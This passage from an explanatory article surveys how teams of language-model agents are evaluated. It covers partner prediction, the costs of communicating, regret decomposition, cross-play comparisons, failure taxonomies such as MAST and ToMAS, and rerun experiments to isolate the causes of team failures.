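| Model | Reliable | Wrong context | Missing detail | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
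| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Hy4 | 98.8 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 14.5 | 73.8 | 89.3 |

Most models coped well when a colleague didn't reply, which is easy to notice, but many accepted a plausible answer to the wrong question. GPT-5.6 Sol followed up on such answers 46.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, although the two were almost equally accurate with reliable colleagues. Recovering from a missing reply could still be slow. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 5.0 rounds instead of 2.2 and spent about half of the extra rounds waiting.

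Huang and colleagues gave six of the models increasingly specific hints to find out where recovery failed, from a warning that something was wrong to the exact corrective action. With these hints, four models did nearly as well when given wrong-context answers as they had with reliable colleagues, so their main problem was noticing the error or choosing what to do about it. The other two did badly even when the hint named the corrective action, which suggests that they also had trouble carrying it out or using the corrected information.

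Accuracy dropped sharply when three colleagues each failed in a different way. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19.6% of these tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six models shown, solved 45.2%. Real colleagues may be harder to work with, since these always gave the right information when the agent asked properly.

### When each choice pays

The best choice depends on how much each message reduces the payoff and how long the partnership will last. Suppose the agent and its partner will work together for ten rounds, the agent sees the partner's pick after each round, and every message reduces the payoff by c.

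| What the agent does | Total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Only watches | 84.3 |
| Asks for the partner's type at the start | 89 − c |
| Asks for the partner's pick every round | 100 − 10c |
| Agrees on a fixed split at the start | 100 − c |

A fixed split is best if the partner can keep to it. A zone keeper that has to look after its area can't, so the agent has to choose among the other three options. It should ask for the pick every round if c is below about 1.2, ask once for the type if c is between 1.2 and 4.7, and just watch if c is higher. A longer partnership hardly changes the upper limit, which stays below 5, because the agent would soon learn the type by watching.

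Watching is less useful when the agent can't see its partner's actions or when several goals would explain them equally well. Asking is then more useful, provided that the answer could change what the agent does and the partner is likely to understand the question. If the partner's answers may be wrong, the agent should allow for the burden of a second question, especially when acting on a mistake would have serious consequences.

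Prediction is most useful when the agent can neither see the partner nor wait for a reply, as when two robots enter a narrow passage from opposite ends. The agent should then weigh all the likely actions instead of assuming one, and check its prediction as soon as the partner comes into view.

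## Measuring what a team loses

A team's score doesn't show why the team fell short. If it earns 7 of 10 possible points, its members may have predicted each other badly, ignored good predictions, or met partners whose choices nobody could have predicted. An evaluator can start to tell these causes apart by repeating the tasks while changing what an agent knows about its partner, or by removing the partner.

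### Teams to compare

Suppose that in the two-job example, half of all partners are nearest-first and half are zone keepers, each partnership lasts ten rounds, and an agent working alone would need two rounds to do both jobs.

| Set-up | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| One agent does both jobs | 5.0 |
| The agent ignores its partner | 6.7 |
| The agent learns the partner's type by watching | 8.4 |
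| The agent knows the partner's policy | 8.9 |
| The agent knows every pick in advance | 10.0 |

The agent that ignores its partner treats both picks as equally likely, so it always goes near. Watching the partner adds 1.7 a round, which is 79% of the 2.2 that knowing the partner's policy would add. The missing 0.5 is the agent's model loss. Knowing every pick in advance would add another 1.1, but this isn't model loss, because even a correct model can't predict when a nearest-first partner will happen to go far. Comparing the agent only with one that knew every pick would therefore overstate the model loss.

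To measure model loss, the evaluator should describe the partner's policy to the agent but leave the partner unchanged, since a change in the partner could by itself raise or lower the score. If the agent can't use a description of a policy, the evaluator can train another agent with that partner and use its score as the target.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) places models on a similar scale. Each model chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The bottom of the scale was a policy that trusts every scout, and the top was one that ignores the unreliable scout as soon as other reports expose it. Newer Claude models scored closer to the top.

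Comparing a team with a single agent shows whether the team is worth having, provided both have the same total budget. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave either one agent 60 steps for a household task or two agents 30 steps each. Most of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL, did better as a pair, but the InternVL3.5 models did worse. As the team grew to five agents with the same total budget, scores generally rose and then fell.

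Unequal budgets can make a team look much better than it is. In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 software projects for security flaws and coordinated through a forum. They found 266 flaws, while agents that each searched part of the code independently found 21. But the coordinated agents used about four times as many tokens and could search anywhere, while the others had to stay in each project's core code. In the core code alone, the two groups found about the same number of flaws per token.

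### Varying the partner

A single average over partners hides which ones cause the trouble. The evaluator should therefore pair each agent with each kind of partner and report the whole cross-play table. For the two-job example, such a table might look like this:

| The agent | Nearest-first | Zone keeper | Alternating partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes far | 9.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Always goes near | 4.6 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
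| Knows the partner's policy | 9.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |

If all three partners are equally common, always going near earns 6.8 on average and always going far earns 5.3. If nine in ten partners are nearest-first and the rest are zone keepers, always going far earns more, 8.3 compared with 5.0. Subtracting each entry from the bottom entry in its column gives the loss with that partner, and readers can then recalculate the average for the mix of partners they expect.

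Copies of the agent make poor test partners, as the self-play scores in Overcooked and Hanabi illustrate. Language models with the same weights also tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 identical agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 created a code branch with the same name.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game that rewards general progress and coordination separately. Teams that mixed models made more general progress than teams that used a single model but earned less for coordination, a loss that a total score could have hidden. GPT-5.4 also did well at the basic game but much worse at coordinating.

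### Predicting a partner and responding to it

An agent can predict its partner well and still respond poorly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best response to its partner.

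An evaluator can split this regret into two parts by working out what the agent would have earned by following its own predictions:

regret = [value(best response to the partner) − value(best response to the prediction)] + [value(best response to the prediction) − value(what the agent did)]

The first bracket is the model loss. The second is what the agent loses by not acting on its prediction. Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a nearest-first partner will go near with probability 0.9, but goes near itself 40% of the time. It earns 7.24 instead of 9, and the loss of 1.76 is all in the second bracket. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to make either pick, and so always goes near, loses 4.4, all in the first bracket.

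Riemer and colleagues tested language models in 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1 and a loss −1, so an agent choosing at random would have a regret of 1 per round. For comparison, they wrote a simple program that counts the partner's past moves and learns which replies score highest.

| Agent | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
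|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost as well as the counting program did, yet it played about as badly as an agent choosing at random. That game is competitive, but Mixtral had the same problem in Battle of the Sexes, where both players gain by choosing the same option, though each prefers a different one. Mixtral predicted its partner's move correctly 97.3% of the time. If it had acted on its predictions, its regret would have been 0.22 per round, but its actual regret was 2.06. Including the prediction in the prompt before Mixtral chose its move barely changed its regret (2.08).

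The researchers then gave Llama 3 70B its partner's next move. Its regret was 0.24 in rock, paper, scissors and 1.34 in Battle of the Sexes, compared with 0.08 and 0.21 for the counting program, which had to learn both the partner's habits and the payoffs. A better partner model could not have lowered Llama 3's regret, since it already had the correct prediction.

The distilled DeepSeek model had the opposite pattern. It played better than its stated predictions would have allowed, so the second bracket is negative, at −0.47. A test of stated predictions can therefore underrate an agent as well as overrate it. The model's success also depended on the partner. When the partner adapted to its moves, the model's regret was 0.05 in Battle of the Sexes but 0.91 in rock, paper, scissors.

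Prediction accuracy also depends on how the evaluator asks for the prediction. When Mixtral had to reason step by step before predicting in rock, paper, scissors, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 33.5%. When it was given the same kind of prompt before choosing a move, its regret rose only from 0.54 to 0.65. Asking for a prediction can also change what the agent does, as forced prediction did in the household tasks. An evaluator can avoid this by asking a copy of the agent and letting the original continue.

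These language models are now old and the games were tiny, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the problem as current and calls it a gap between knowing and doing. Anthropic similarly reports that its 2026 models all understood in the abstract that agreement among agents isn't necessarily evidence, but didn't reliably act on this unprompted.

### Where teams of language models fall short

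*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes several of these comparisons in a role-playing game where 3 to 20 agents with different skills gather materials, make things and fight. Agents can't see each other's observations or past actions, so they coordinate through chat. Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the 100 main tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. These are small or older models, so we can infer little from their scores about what the strongest current ones could do.

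Shu and colleagues compared the Gemini team with other set-ups:

| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% |
| Shared plan written by people, no chat | 17.6% |
| No chat | 22.9% |
| One agent with every role and item | 28.6% |
| Ordinary team | 52.0% |
| One agent reads all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

The team clearly did better than the single agent, but the single agent probably also had fewer actions, because each agent acts once a round. The agent in the last row knew everything the others had said but not their policies, and it also acted as a coordinator, so the 8-point gain doesn't measure the loss from incomplete models.

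That gain may also be smaller than it looks. Percentages such as 22.9 and 28.6 can't come from running 100 tasks once, but they match 8 and 10 tasks out of 35. Shu and colleagues used a 35-task subset for other tests, and the ordinary team completed 54.3% of it, or 19 tasks. If the comparisons used the same subset, reading all the messages helped the team complete only two more tasks, and the shared plan led it to complete about two fewer. Shu and colleagues suggest that agents following a fixed plan get stuck when a teammate falls behind and they can't ask about it. This is plausible but needs more evidence.

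They also trace which actions contributed to a success. They report that less than a third of Gemini's actions did, but they count every action in a failed task as wasted. In the tasks that Gemini completed, the share was 61%.

In Khatua and colleagues' coding tasks, pairs of agents did much worse than a single agent. Letting the agents talk reduced conflicting edits for most models but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature to build, and the features succeeded or failed independently, success would fall to about 57% and 47% just because more things could go wrong. The actual drop was larger, which suggests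 that coordination also became harder.

Measuring conflicts alone can make isolated agents look like good teammates. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often edited the same files, but few of their changes made it into the final code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in by hardly touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes in. None of the groups, including Sonnet 5's, made a good game.

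In another Anthropic experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups using Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups using other Claude models were right 17% to 36% of the time. The single agent's score rules out the difficulty of the decision as the main cause of the groups' errors, but it doesn't show whether agents failed to share their private facts or failed to change their minds when others shared theirs.

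*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person, such as the users placing a group food order. It tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four environments. In all four, the group's results were worse when each person had an agent than when one agent served everyone. Some of this loss may come from users wanting different things rather than from misunderstanding.

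### How many failures come from a wrong partner model

The comparisons above measure how much a team loses, but not how often a wrong partner model is responsible. Researchers have tried to find out by reading records of failed runs. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted failures in seven systems into 14 kinds, a classification called MAST. About 42% of the failures concerned the task's specification or the system's design, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were problems with checking the result. The published version adds a collection of more than 1,600 labelled runs and reports high agreement between the people who developed the classification.

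"Misalignment between agents" covers more than wrong partner models. It includes ignoring a colleague's input and failing to ask for clarification, but also conversations that restart unexpectedly, which may be a software fault. The kinds of failure also depend on how the system works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that don't share a workspace or memory. Some MAST failures can't happen in such systems, but other failures become possible, such as never discovering that a colleague has a useful ability.

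Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, went through runs that carried the misalignment label and looked for clear errors about a partner. A run counted only if it met four conditions:

- Another agent had an identifiable role, belief, intention or piece of knowledge.
- The acting agent failed to take it into account.
- The record contained enough evidence to identify a better action.
- The researchers could turn the case into a question with a reasonably clear answer.

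In one such case, an agent that managed a Spotify account needed an access token, but its supervisor supplied passwords.

Of the 242 runs the researchers examined, 39 (16%) met all four conditions, 21 were ambiguous, 146 failed at least one condition, and 36 didn't involve a suitable partner. They set aside another 258 runs because the "partner" was only a program that executed code, so the problem was in how the agent used a tool. If these are included, runs with clear errors about a partner make up about 8% of the 500 total.

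A wrong partner model may also have caused some of the other 92%, because a run with one could still fail the test if the record didn't show what the better action was. In the ambiguous cases, two explanations often fitted. For example, a programming agent ignored a requirement for a command-line program, but a setting that specified a graphical one could have caused this on its own.

The share also varied greatly with the language model. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company and supplied 217 of the 242 runs, the researchers found clear partner errors in 28 of 53 runs with GPT-4o, 4 of 47 with Claude, 4 of 31 with Qwen, and none of 86 with CodeLlama. The overall 16% therefore depends heavily on how many runs used each model. Two people agreed on 17 of 18 cases in a trial of the method, which suggests that the conditions are clear but doesn't make the sample representative. Ishfaq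 and Melo also tried to train a small model on the 39 cases, but the training settings left it practically unchanged, so the attempt doesn't show whether such training helps.

In the coding tasks of Khatua and colleagues, wrong expectations made up a higher share of the failures, at 42%, while broken commitments made up 32% and poor communication 26%. These categories don't match those of ToMAS, and even the wrong expectations may not come from a missing partner model. The agent had received its partner's plan, and nobody tested whether it could repeat that plan correctly while ignoring it. Khatua and colleagues suggest that wrong expectations may also arise because models learn to distrust statements they can't check, and these agents couldn't see each other's code.

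Teams sometimes fail for reasons that better predictions about partners would not fix, such as replies in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) examined errors in AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task. The agents used Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. On a set of mathematics problems, 57% of the errors occurred because a reply in the wrong format left the system without a final answer. On a set of science questions, format problems caused only about a fifth of the errors.

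### Changing one cause at a time

Reading a failed run shows what happened, but not what would have happened if the agents had behaved differently. For example, Liu and colleagues found that teams whose agents asked about each other's state or location had lower success rates, by 10 percentage points when agents could work in parallel and 16 when they had to pass objects to each other. Khatua and colleagues also found more questions in runs with conflicting edits. Agents probably ask more when they are already in trouble, so banning questions could make matters worse.

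To separate the causes, an evaluator can restart each failed run shortly before the failure and change one thing:

| Change | Likely cause if the run now succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | Chance |
| Give the agent its partner's true state and plan | A missing or wrong partner model |
| Also name the best response | Failure to act on the model |
| Repair message delivery, formats or tools | Protocol or tools |
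| Remove a contradictory instruction | Conflicting instructions |

The unchanged rerun is essential because language models often behave differently the second time. If 20 out of 100 failed runs succeed when repeated unchanged, and 50 succeed when the agent is told its partner's plan, the information accounts for about 30 of the 50 successes. The evaluator should also add an equally long but irrelevant note to some runs, because any interruption might make the agent reconsider.

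A run can fail for two reasons at once. Suppose an agent misunderstands its partner's plan and its tools also reject its files. The run will still fail if only one problem is fixed, so an evaluator who tests each fix separately would wrongly rule out both causes. Testing both fixes together avoids this mistake. Because a failure can have more than one cause, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure.

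Several studies have made parts of this comparison. Riemer and colleagues supplied the partner's next move, which let them distinguish wrong predictions from poor responses, but only in small games. *The Specification Gap* distinguished the effects of missing information from those of coordination, and *Beyond Perfect Teammates* used hints to distinguish failures to find a remedy from failures to apply it.

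Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group food orders unchanged, and also with agents blocked from placing an order until they had read their messages. The block rescued more orders than the unchanged rerun, so the failures were at least partly due to agents acting before reading information they already had. When agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results, which suggests the problem there was unclear instructions or authority. None of these studies tried all five changes on the same failures, so the share of team failures that better partner models would prevent is still unknown.
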